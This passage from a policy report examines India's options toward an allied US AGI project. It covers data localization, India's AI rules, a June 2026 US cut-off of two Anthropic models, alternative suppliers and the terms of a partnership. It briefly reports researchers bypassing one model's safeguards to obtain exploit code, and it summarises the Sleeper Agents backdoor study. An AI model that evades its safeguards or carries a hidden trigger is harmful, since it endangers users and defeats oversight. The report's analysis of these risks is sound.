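In annual reports on trade barriers, the US trade representative objects most consistently to the payment order. The reports say that the Reserve Bank issued it without consulting the companies, and that storing Indian data separately makes fraud harder to detect across a global network. Lobby groups for companies such as Amazon and Microsoft add that duplicate data centres waste money. In June 2019 Reuters reported that Washington had told India it might limit H-1B visas for countries with localization rules, though the State Department denied any such plan. In the trade framework of February 2026 the two governments promised to address barriers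 to digital trade but left the details to later talks.

The American case against India's data rules is weaker than it was. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for global rules on the free flow of data at the World Trade Organization. Since April 2025 it has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and several other countries. India's 2023 act takes a similar approach, so the two countries could probably agree on a list of restricted countries more easily than on payment data.

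### Measures to fill Indian data centres

Rhodium Group warns that localization measures, partly designed to raise demand for Indian data centres, could strain technology ties with the United States. Anupam Shrivastava told the Press Trust of India that the telecom rules would cause "a massive surge" in demand. He runs the Indian business of Submer, a data-centre company that would benefit from such a surge. But network logs need storage rather than AI chips, so the rules would do little to use India's spare AI capacity.

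*Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Indian government's Economic Survey of January 2026, contains a proposal that matters more for an AGI project. It rejects requiring companies to process data in India, but suggests that those using Indian data on a large scale, for example to train general-purpose models, keep an up-to-date copy of "relevant datasets and derived artefacts" in the country. Under the proposal, regulators could order such a company to delete data, or to retrain or stop using a model. The survey is advice from the finance ministry's economists, not law.

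Companies that earned a lot from Indian data would also have to contribute in return. They could train models for local needs, pay for Indian research, share data or compute, or support laboratories and courses. Companies that used certified Indian data centres would get fewer audits and faster approvals.

Storing copies of text would add little demand for data centres. If 100 million Indians each exchanged 100 kilobytes of text a week with a chatbot, a full copy would take up about 520 terabytes a year, which fits in one cabinet of hard drives.

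"Derived artefacts" is a much bigger concern, because the survey does not define the term. If it included model weights, the project would have to keep a copy of its weights, its most valuable secret, in India. The survey probably does not intend this, since it calls regulating AI by controlling where a model's parameters are impractical. It would restrict exports of weights derived from Indian data only in narrow, high-risk cases. But a frontier model could well count as high-risk, so the project would need a written exemption before it trained on Indian data.

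### Indian training data sent to an American cluster

If the project trained a model in Texas on Indian data, the 2023 act would leave it free to use posts that people had made public themselves and data that did not identify anyone. From May 2027, a company will generally need a person's specific consent to train on their private conversations or medical records, and will have to stop processing the data if the person withdraws consent. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, but the act does not specify what happens to a model already trained on the data.

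The act also exempts research that meets government standards and is not used to make decisions about particular people. It is unclear whether training a commercial model would count.

India's rules would block a joint project's access to Indian payment records and detailed maps. The Reserve Bank's 24-hour allowance is for processing payments and could hardly cover months of training. Losing these data would probably do little harm to a general-purpose model, which can learn Indian languages and much else from other sources.

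### Indian queries sent to a model abroad

People in India can already use AI models hosted in the United States, and India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 will not stop this. The act will apply to foreign companies that offer services to people in India. They will have to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year, even if the user deletes the account. The Indian government will also be able to demand information from them for certain purposes and, where it sees a risk to national security, forbid the company from telling the user about the demand.

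The government could block the flow of user data out of India by designating an AI company as a significant data fiduciary and specifying chatbot conversations as data that must stay in the country. OpenAI, with its many Indian users, would be an obvious candidate. It would then have to either stop serving Indians or run its model in India, which would mean putting the weights there and exposing the project to a greater risk of theft.

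The project's ownership also matters because Rule 15 of the 2025 rules lets the Indian government set conditions on making personal data available to a foreign state, its agencies or anyone under its control. Malviya and Singh read the draft version as allowing such transfers only if the company meets those conditions. A private American laboratory would not normally fall under this rule, but Belfield's partnership might if the US government controlled it. India has not yet published any conditions. If it required its approval before a foreign government saw the data, an American company that received a CLOUD Act order could not obey both governments.

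### Project data held in India

Weights, code and test results are not personal data, so the 2023 act would not stop the project from moving them out of India, though American export controls would still apply. The act also exempts most processing of foreigners' personal data under a contract with a foreign company. For example, a centre in Visakhapatnam could serve Japanese users and send their records to the United States.

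The harder problem would be keeping the project's secrets from the Indian government. Under the Information Technology Act of 2000, the government can order whoever runs a computer to help decrypt its contents on grounds such as national security. Refusal can bring up to seven years in prison. If the project held the decryption keys in the United States, its Indian staff might be unable to comply and could still face prosecution. Since 2022, companies have also had to report many kinds of cyber incident to India's computer emergency team within six hours. A secret project might not want to disclose a breach so quickly.

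India's government could remove many of the privacy obstacles if it wanted the project to succeed. The 2023 act lets it exempt any company from any of the act's provisions for a set period, without a vote in parliament. It can grant these exemptions until May 2032, five years after the section allowing them takes effect. The exemptions would not cover the rules on payment data, telecom networks, maps or decryption orders. Relying on them would also make access depend on the goodwill of whichever government was in office.

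### The AI rules a partner would meet

India has no general AI law. The IT ministry's governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary commitments, with a group of officials to coordinate policy and an expert committee to advise them. Some rules are binding, such as the requirement since February 2026 that online platforms label realistic images, audio and video made with AI.

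Indian policy can change abruptly. In March 2024 the ministry told companies to get government permission before releasing "under-tested" AI models in India, then dropped the demand two weeks later after start-ups protested. The episode is mildly reassuring because officials listened, but a project with a strict training timetable could not plan around such reversals.

The Economic Survey also calls for publishing safety test results as a "non-negotiable condition". A guarded AGI project could publish summaries, but full results might reveal dangerous abilities or ways around its safeguards.

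India could do little by itself to check the project's safety. In January 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute, designed as a network of universities and other institutions rather than one large laboratory. A year later the survey still described it as "proposed". The IndiaAI Mission's original budget allotted 204.6 million rupees (about $2.1 million), or 0.2 per cent of the total, to all its work on safe and trusted AI. Britain gave the task force that became its own institute an initial £100 million. The Indian institute has published no well-known test of a frontier model.

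The survey suggests joint evaluations with the British or American institutes and shared access to computing power. India could usefully test whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Tamil or Bengali. For most other risks, India would have to trust its partners' results.

Copyright could cost the project money, but India's leading proposal would also make training on Indian works easier. In December 2025 a committee set up by the commerce ministry proposed giving AI developers an automatic licence to train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully obtained. Authors and publishers could not refuse, but developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, dissented and wanted training to be free, with an opt-out for rights holders.

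The committee did not set a rate. Indian subscriptions might bring in at most about $10 billion a year, and a 1 per cent rate on that would come to $100 million. The project could easily afford that, and a developer would owe nothing until its model earned money.

Indian law on training AI models on copyrighted work remains unsettled. The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 for training on its articles without permission. OpenAI argued that the court had no jurisdiction because the training took place outside India. If Indian courts accepted that argument, a project could reduce its legal risk by training abroad, which would be another reason to keep its main cluster in the United States.

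## What can India do if it is cut off or left out?

India could keep most everyday AI services going without American frontier models, mainly by running open-weight models on chips already in the country. But it would not yet have a model that matches the strongest American ones at finding security flaws, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. India briefly faced a partial cutoff in June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from using the two newest models from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude.

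### The June 2026 cut-off

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it publicly. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, reports that the model found a flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so they could repair their own systems first.

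The Indian payment companies Razorpay and Pine Labs, along with the owner of Paytm, pressed Anthropic for early access to its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). In late May, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) still had no access and were using a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to search their software for flaws, according to The Star's *Indian government, tech firms running tests for Mythos threat* (2026). By 6 June, some Indian agencies and companies had gained access to Mythos by joining Glasswing, according to Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026).

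On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, though its older models kept working.

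The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was slight because less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others could check the claim.

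Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

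Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. On 26 June the US government approved restoring it to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic kept negotiating with officials about the rest. CERT-In, India's computer emergency team, had access by early November, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. That was nearly five months after the cut-off. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Washington can evidently influence who gets a model even when no formal export control is in force.

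The directive made no exception for allies. British and Japanese users lost Fable 5 at the same time as Indian users, so neither a defence treaty nor membership of Pax Silica would have preserved India's access.

### What it did to Indian companies

The immediate damage in India was small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short for many companies to depend on it. The Hindu BusinessLine's *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026) found "no direct impact yet" on 13 June. If the same order had come a year after the model's release, it could have stopped hospital software, bank systems and call centres at once.

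Indian companies were already tying themselves closely to Anthropic. TCS had just agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees, and both Anthropic and OpenAI describe India as their second-largest market, according to *As Anthropic suspends access to new models, India debates its AI future* (Singh, 2026). By August, Anthropic was serving Indian customers from Amazon's data centres in India, according to The Pioneer. Local servers would not have helped in June, because the order depended on who the user was, not where the servers were.

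Companies with staff in both countries worried most about nationality. Atomicwork, a software start-up, has about 25 employees in the United States, but much of its engineering team is in Bengaluru. Its chief executive, Vijay Rayapati, told Singh that any company whose AI staff were not all US citizens was now at a disadvantage. An order like this one could also stop an AGI project's Indian researchers from using the model they helped build.

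The cut-off also revived demands for sovereign AI. Singh reports that Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, called technology "the ultimate weapon" and urged Indian organisations to use smaller open-source models, Indian or Chinese. One proposal was a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*). The government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy.

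Nandan Nilekani and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of the Tata Group's holding company, want India to concentrate on applications and business services instead of frontier models, Outlook Business reports. This would cost much less, and the June episode weakens the case for it only for applications that run on a single supplier's model. A company that has tested its product on two or three models can change supplier within days. Without that testing, the change may take months, because switching can require new performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification, as Gupta (2026) notes in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*.

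India has not pulled back from American models since then. On 3 December, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned a laboratory in India whose first projects could include government portals.

### What did Washington promise?

S. Krishnan of the IT ministry raised the cut-off with American officials at the June Pax Silica summit, while Fable 5 was still switched off. He received an oral assurance that access, once provided, would continue. "I think that was an assurance," he told Seth (2026) in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*.

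As Krishnan worded it, the promise has two large gaps. First, it covers technology "once it is provided", so it would not oblige Washington to release a new model to India. CERT-In went without Mythos 5 from June until about November. Second, in another interview he described the promise as applying to "trusted partners", according to ANI's *US-India AI Talks* (2026), but nobody has published a list of those partners or explained how a country could lose that status.

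In his comments to ANI, Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, did not repeat the promise that Krishnan described. He said the United States would take a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models and that the talks were too sensitive to discuss in public.

No well-known published text binds the United States to keep supplying India. The Pax Silica declaration promises only to "endeavor" to provide access. The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 grants no automatic access to controlled technology, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026).

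Fable 5's return doesn't show that the assurance works, since the model came back for everyone. A real test would be a dispute in which Washington wanted something from India and had a reason to use AI access to get it. Jaspreet Bindra, an Indian AI consultant quoted by Gupta, fears that case-by-case approval will turn access into a "bilateral bargaining tool", and the 2025 oil tariff gives him good reason to.

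Despite the US assurance on AI access, Krishnan wants "three or four reliable and trusted sources of supply" for each important technology, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. For AI, the candidates are India's own models, open-weight models from China or the United States, and partnerships with middle powers.

### Indian models on Indian-owned chips

The government's main AI program is the IndiaAI Mission, which has 103.72 billion rupees (roughly $1.1 billion) to spend over five years. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the mission had set up 27 data and AI laboratories by June 2026, in addition to the pool of about 38,000 chips. The proposed annual fund of 500 billion rupees would be about 24 times the mission's average yearly budget, but it would take 20 years to reach $100 billion, which is still well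 short of Belfield's estimate for frontier training.

The mission supports several model developers. The best known is Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, which presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (weights) at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, builds smaller models for India's main languages. By comparison, China's Moonshot had published a model with about a trillion parameters in July 2025. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but the gap shows how much less compute the Indian developers have had.

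No well-known independent test places an Indian model near the frontier. Sarvam compared its larger model mostly with open-weight models of similar size, which is a fair way to judge a start-up but is weak evidence of whether India could do without Claude. The government's choices are better evidence. According to Gupta, while the IT ministry waited for Mythos 5, it tested critical code with other frontier models and was still working on Indian ones.

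Indian models are more useful for tasks that depend less on frontier capability. A ministry that wants to transcribe calls from farmers in Bhojpuri or Marathi may get better results from a small model trained on those languages than from a much larger general one. It can also run the small model cheaply and keep it for as long as it likes. Many public services involve tasks like this, and within a few years India could protect these tasks from a cut-off at a price it can afford.

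Chips remain a weak point. India depends heavily on imported processors, according to ISAS (2026), and the United States controls the export of the best ones. If Washington cut off both models and chips, India could keep using the chips it had, but they would wear out or become outdated within about five years.

### Chinese models on Indian servers

The best open-weight model is far better than anything India has made. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

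India has enough public chips to run a trillion-parameter model. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80, so one working copy needs about 16 chips. If all 38,000 chips in the public pool were H100s, they could run nearly 2,400 copies. That would be plenty for government departments and banks, but running that many would leave no chips for research.

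Gupta reports that Indian companies were already evaluating the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Qwen in the summer. The Indian government has been inconsistent about DeepSeek, another Chinese model. In January 2025 the IT minister said India would host it on Indian servers. Days later it emerged that the finance ministry had told its staff not to use DeepSeek or ChatGPT on office computers, because of the risk to confidential documents.

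Hosting a model in India addresses the finance ministry's fear, since no documents leave the building, but it does not show that the model is safe. A developer can train a model to behave well until it meets a particular trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes models trained to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. There is no well-known case of a Chinese company doing this on purpose, but Indian engineers could not rule it out by inspecting the weights. The risk is tolerable for translating leaflets, but not for writing the code of a power grid that Chinese hackers may want to attack.

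Relying on Chinese models could also reduce Washington's goodwill toward India. Bindra warns that the United States might read their widespread use as a "geopolitical signal", and it would fit poorly with India's membership of Pax Silica. This risk is hard to justify when Ergo is only about three months behind Kimi. India could use American open weights for most public work and lose very little, and Washington could not switch off a copy India had already downloaded.

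China may not keep publishing its best weights either. Jaipragas reported that Beijing, like Washington, had indicated it would shut other countries out of frontier models, and Alibaba never released the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. If China imposed export controls on weights, India could keep the models it had already downloaded but would not get newer ones. If China stopped publishing and the frontier kept advancing at the same pace, a model three months behind today would be 15 months behind a year from now. China could also license exports country by country, and India, a rival with which it has a border dispute, would probably not be among the first approved.

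### France, Japan and the Emirates

Partnerships with middle powers have so far brought India more compute than models. The largest is with the United Arab Emirates, whose state-owned company G42 agreed in February 2026 to build a supercomputer in India with the American chip company Cerebras. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the Emirates will pay for it and that Indian rules will govern its data. Its planned capacity is 8 exaflops, or 8 billion billion calculations a second. If that figure uses the same measure as Nvidia's rating for the H100, the machine would match about 8,000 of those chips and add roughly a fifth to India's public pool of compute.

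The deal spreads the cost, but the chips are still American. Joshi argues that most countries cannot realistically achieve complete AI sovereignty and should instead divide their dependence among several partners. This works when the partners have different suppliers. But the UAE and India both depend on the United States for advanced chips, so neither could do much to help the other in a dispute with Washington.

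India could turn to France for models. Mistral, the leading French AI company, publishes the weights of many of its models, and Sarvam built its own model on one of them in 2025. India and France co-chaired the Paris AI summit that February. During the June cut-off, President Emmanuel Macron said the two countries were exploring deeper cooperation in AI (Kapoor 2026, *National Security vs AI Access*). Mistral is a politically safer supplier for India than China, but its models have so far trailed the best American and Chinese ones.

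French diplomacy would not give India a model to use if Washington withdrew one. France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which it signed in November 2026 with Canada and four other countries, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

Japan and India launched an AI cooperation initiative in August 2025, and the European Union's trade pact with India will make it easier for researchers to move between the two. Japan and the Netherlands make equipment that American chip production depends on, which gives them leverage India lacks. They could use that leverage to bargain for access for a group that included India. But both are on Forethought's list of founders, and a government that can join the leading project has little reason to use its leverage to help countries outside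 it.

### How good is the best alternative?

If India were cut off, it would still have a good alternative for most work. An Indian bank that lost access to Fable 5 could answer customers, summarise documents and write ordinary software with an open-weight model a few months older, and few of its customers would notice. The bank would do best to choose that model before a cut-off and test it regularly.

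Cybersecurity is the exception, because a defender has to find flaws before an attacker with a better model does. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in this field, about twice the general gap. In July, CERT-In was using substitute models to test government systems in a "war room", according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Krishnan judged them 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos. He did not explain how officials had measured this, and an average can mislead because a single missed flaw may be enough to let an attacker in.

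Each alternative would also leave India dependent on somebody.

| Alternative | Who could stop new supplies | What India would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Indian models | United States, through chips | The models, the data and the engineers |
| Chinese open weights | China, and the United States through chips | Every copy already downloaded |
| American open weights | United States | Every copy already downloaded |
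| Emirati supercomputer | United States, through chips and parts | The machine, until it wears out |
| French open weights | France, and the United States through chips | Every copy already downloaded |

All of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. If an allied AGI project kept its strongest models to itself, India would be further behind than the estimated gap. For example, if the project used each model internally for nine months before releasing it, and open-weight developers stayed three months behind the released version, India would be a year behind the project while the published gap was still three months.

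Secrecy could also widen the published gap. Developers who follow the leaders learn from models they can use, and some may train directly on those models' answers, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in January 2025. They could not do this with models they had no access to. If the project also used its hidden models to speed up its own research, its lead might grow with each generation.

India's alternatives would help most if the leading developers kept selling their best models, because India could then replace a lost supplier with one nearly as good. They would help much less if a project kept its best models secret. Indian hospitals and banks would still have useful AI, but India's armed forces and cyber defenders could face rivals whose systems India could neither buy nor copy.

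## Would India accept junior status, and on what terms?

India would probably accept a junior place in an allied AGI project if it got dependable access to the models and stayed free to build its own. It has joined several international ventures without a vote and has refused pacts that would have given it one. It has been much less willing to accept binding limits on matters it considers vital, such as nuclear weapons and import tariffs. Forethought's condition that India give up training its own frontier models would therefore be a bigger obstacle than the lack of a vote.

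### What India has accepted and refused

| Offer | India's answer | Vote | Main gain | Free to leave? | Limits on India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Refused | Equal vote at conferences, unequal rights | Civilian nuclear technology | Yes, at three months' notice | No nuclear weapons |
| ITER fusion project, 2006 | Accepted | Veto on major decisions | Shared fusion know-how | Only after ten years | None on other ties |
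| US nuclear deal, 2008 | Accepted | Two-party agreement | Fuel and reactors | Yes, but safeguards continue | Inspection of civilian sites |
| CERN associate membership, 2017 | Accepted | None | Contracts and staff posts | Yes | None on other ties |
| Fighter project with Russia | Left in 2018 | Joint say | Less technology than India wanted | Yes | None on other ties |
| RCEP, an Asian trade pact, 2019 | Refused | Decisions by consensus | Export markets | Yes, at six months' notice | Lower tariffs, including on Chinese goods |
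| Trade pillar of the US-led Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, 2022 | Refused, but joined the other three pillars | Equal say | No tariff cuts | Yes | Possible rules on labour, the environment and data |
| Artemis Accords on space exploration, 2023 | Accepted | None | Astronaut training, agreed alongside | Yes, nonbinding | Shared principles only |
| F-35 aircraft, 2025 | No purchase | None | Advanced aircraft | Not settled | Possibly no Russian S-400s |

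CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is the clearest case of India choosing junior status and paying for it. Associate membership costs India 11.5 million Swiss francs a year and gives it no vote in the governing council, according to The Hindu. In return, Indian companies can bid for engineering contracts and Indian scientists can apply for staff jobs. CERN says India may also attend council meetings. India had been an observer since 2002, and moving up to associate membership took about 15 years.

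ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, gave India far more power. The treaty text in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) requires the seven members to agree unanimously on the total budget, the director-general and the admission of new members. On many lesser matters, if the members cannot reach consensus, their votes are weighted by contribution. India pays about 9 per cent of the construction cost and Europe about 45 per cent, but either can block a decision that requires unanimity.

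As a member of RCEP, too, India could have blocked joint decisions or left at six months' notice. It still withdrew from the negotiations in November 2019, after seven years, mainly because it feared a surge in Chinese imports. The fighter project with Russia, in which India was meant to be a co-developer, failed because India objected to the cost, the aircraft's performance and its own small share of the work and technology.

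### Which terms predict acceptance?

Voting rights predict India's choices poorly. India accepted CERN and the Artemis Accords without a vote and turned down RCEP, which offered one. Freedom to leave doesn't distinguish the offers India accepted from those it rejected either. Nearly all of them allowed India to leave, and it accepted ITER, which restricted leaving the most.

Technology matters more to India than status. Every offer India accepted brought technology, training or contracts, and India left the Russian project when it expected to get too little of these. But technology was not enough when the offer also limited a vital policy, so India refused the NPT even though the treaty promised help with civilian nuclear power.

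The best predictor of India's refusals is whether an offer would limit its own policies. Such limits explain why India refused the NPT and RCEP, and probably the trade pillar, where Indian ministers worried about commitments on labour, the environment and data. It is harder to judge how India responds to limits on its ties with other countries, because these offers hardly tested that. India did accept such a limit in its 1971 treaty with Moscow, when it badly needed protection. Nine cases under different governments are only a rough guide, and the F-35 barely counts as one, since the Indian government told parliament in August 2025 that there had been no formal discussions about it.

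India has refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) even though signing could help it gain a veto over nuclear export rules. It wants to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets these rules by consensus, but some members object that India has not signed the treaty. In 2018 the government told parliament that it was not considering signing the NPT as a precondition for joining, according to DT Next's *India not considering any proposal to sign NPT as precondition* (2018).

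India's response to the NPT also shows that its stated objections may not be its real ones. India publicly called the treaty discriminatory, but IDSA's *NPT@50* uses Indian government papers from April 1968 to argue that officials had already decided to refuse and mainly wanted to keep the nuclear option open. One official advised against proposing amendments because that might imply India would sign an improved treaty. A committee of senior civil servants wanted the delegation to vote for better disarmament terms but still call them insufficient.

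India had no nuclear weapons in 1968, so it was protecting its option to build them. It has no frontier AI model today, but it could likewise want to protect its option to build one. In that case, the project could not win India over by offering it a few more votes.

India's policy on nuclear testing suggests a way around this problem. India refused to sign the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, but it declared a voluntary moratorium after its own tests in May 1998. It repeated that promise in September 2008, when it needed other countries' permission to buy nuclear fuel. India might similarly announce that it has no plans to train a frontier model as long as it has access to the project's models. This would give the United States less certainty than a treaty, but India has kept its promise on testing for 28 years.

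### How much did the nuclear fuel guarantee guarantee?

The 2008 nuclear agreement is the closest precedent for a promise of continued access to AI. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007) commits the United States to help India obtain "reliable, uninterrupted and continual access to fuel supplies" from several countries, and to support an Indian fuel reserve that would last the lifetime of the reactors. If supplies stopped anyway, the two governments would gather friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore the supply.

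The exit clauses weaken these promises. Either side can end the agreement on a year's notice, but India isn't guaranteed supplies for that year, because the side that wants to leave may stop cooperating sooner if it decides that consultations have failed. After termination, India must still accept inspections for as long as the supplied material is usable. The main American fuel commitments are not listed among the terms that survive termination, although under another clause the exit rules are not meant to reduce either side's rights under those commitments.

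The two governments also described the guarantee differently at home. A comparison by the Carnegie Endowment quotes India's foreign minister telling parliament in 2007 that India would have a fuel reserve for the reactors' lifetime, even if cooperation stopped. American officials told Congress that the two sides had not defined the reserve's size, which would depend on practical matters such as price and storage. In *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, Chellaney (2010) argues that the United States kept a legal right to cut India off, and that its assurances that it would do so only in extraordinary circumstances were merely political.

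India accepted the deal despite these gaps, and the government survived a confidence vote over it in July 2008 by 275 votes to 256. The agreement left India's military programme alone. An international waiver that September also let India buy uranium from other countries, so it did not have to rely on the American promise.

India would probably have less choice of supplier in an AGI project than it has for nuclear fuel. If the leading American laboratories merged into one project and India lost access to its best model, it could not turn to another of those laboratories for a replacement. It would therefore need a stronger guarantee of supply than it accepted for nuclear fuel.

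### What does India want?

Rhodium Group expects New Delhi to insist on reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and a strategic role in allied production. S. Krishnan of India's IT ministry raised continued access in Washington in June 2026, and Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, has complained that American trade rules keep changing. India also signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, which is consistent with wanting a role in production. The agreement covers chips, minerals, energy and manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

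Officials also want things that Rhodium's list leaves out. Krishnan wants three or four suppliers of each important technology, which would conflict with any promise to use only the project's models. Officials care about status too. In January 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, publicly objected at Davos to a description of India as part of a second group of AI powers. A project that ranked its partners by tier, as the F-35 programme does, would invite the same objection. It could partly avoid this by giving every partner except the United States the same title and setting out the differences in separate contracts.

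A vote is not prominent among these demands. The US–India compact that SCSP published with ORF America, the American arm of an Indian think tank, drew on talks with more than 120 experts in Washington and Delhi. Its main recommendations, which cover applications, infrastructure, talent and policy, include exporting used American AI chips to India and agreeing who would own jointly developed AI components. They do not include training a frontier model together or giving India a say over American ones.

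At the AI Impact Summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios promised that American companies would build AI infrastructure for partner countries. "They build it; it's yours," he said, as quoted in NYU DRI's *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*. Owning a data centre would be worth much less to India if Washington could still cut off the models that ran in it.

India's terms would probably include a written guarantee of access, freedom to use other suppliers, no treaty ban on Indian models, and some production or research work in India. India would welcome a vote but could trade it for a better guarantee of access.

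### Why a guarantee can be worth more than a vote

If there were a 10 per cent chance each year that Washington would permanently cut India off, India's chance of five uninterrupted years would be 59 per cent (0.9⁵). A binding guarantee that reduced the yearly risk to 2 per cent would raise that chance to 90 per cent.

Suppose instead that India gets a vote, and that this vote would prevent one in twenty proposed cut-offs. The yearly risk of a cut-off would fall only from 10 to 9.5 per cent, and the chance of five uninterrupted years would rise to 61 per cent.

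| India's position | Yearly risk of a cut-off | Chance of five uninterrupted years | Expected years of access, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote and no guarantee | 10% | 59% | 3.69 |
| A vote | 9.5% | 61% | 3.74 |
| A binding guarantee | 2% | 90% | 4.71 |

If each year of access were worth $10 billion to India, the guarantee would be worth about $10.2 billion over the five years and the vote about $0.6 billion. To match the guarantee, the vote would have to prevent four out of five cut-offs, which would make it close to a veto. A vote could also be useful for other decisions, such as when to release a model, but under Forethought's plan the United States could settle ordinary questions alone.

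The example assumes that the guarantee is binding. If a president could ignore it without penalty, the risk would stay at 10 per cent. The oral assurance that Krishnan reported in June 2026 falls well short of what India would need. A stronger guarantee would have the approval of Congress, list the permitted reasons for a cut-off and give India a year's notice. The project could also put money in an account in a third country to cover India's switching costs if Washington broke the agreement. Even then, Congress could later change the law, as it did over Tarapur.

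### When would admitting India pay for the United States?

Admitting India would make sense for the United States only if the benefits outweighed the greater risk of leaks and slower decisions. The Indian engineers and customers that American companies already have do not count as benefits, because they do not depend on membership.

Some invented figures illustrate why the form of membership matters. Suppose a theft of the weights would cost the United States $200 billion. In the earlier example, a second site raised the yearly chance of theft from 5 per cent to nearly 10 per cent, adding an expected cost of about $9.5 billion a year. If India's vote also caused delays costing $2 billion a year, its membership would have to provide benefits worth more than $11.5 billion a year. If India instead had remote access and no vote, and this raised the yearly chance of theft by a quarter of a percentage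 point, the added expected cost would be $0.5 billion a year. India could plausibly justify the smaller sum, for example by policing chip smuggling or testing models in Indian languages.

ITER shows how slow decisions can delay a joint project. Its members once hoped to start operating the reactor in 2016, but under a plan presented in 2024 research would begin in 2034. Unanimous voting explains only part of the delay, much of which came from technical faults and from dividing the manufacturing among the members. Belfield's partnership would train a new model every year or two, so it could not work with delays anywhere near that long.

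### Arrangements between customer and full member

| Arrangement | India gains | India gives up | United States gains | United States gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Dependable use of the models | Its claim to a vote | A more willing partner and a steadier market | A means of pressure |
| Staged entry | A route to fuller membership | Some control over its export rules | Time to test India's safeguards | Freedom to delay promotion indefinitely |
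| Secured site in India | Protection from a sudden cut-off | Land, power and the right to search the site freely | More capacity | Some security and the power to switch off quickly |
| Safety work only | Early access for its testers | A role in building the models | Tests in Indian languages | Some secrecy about unreleased models |
| Distillation corridor | Small models it can keep | Money and engineers' time | Competitors to Chinese open-weight models | Control over published copies |

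**Guaranteed access** would meet India's main need with the least risk to security. *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026) proposes a "Trusted AI Corridor", under which the two governments and the AI companies would agree what assurances India must give to receive the most capable models. Chaudhuri argues that treaty allies already have procedures for handling controlled technology, while India has needed a push from the White House for each major exception. With an agreed procedure, India would no longer have to start again with every new model. A president might resist because Washington would lose some leverage.

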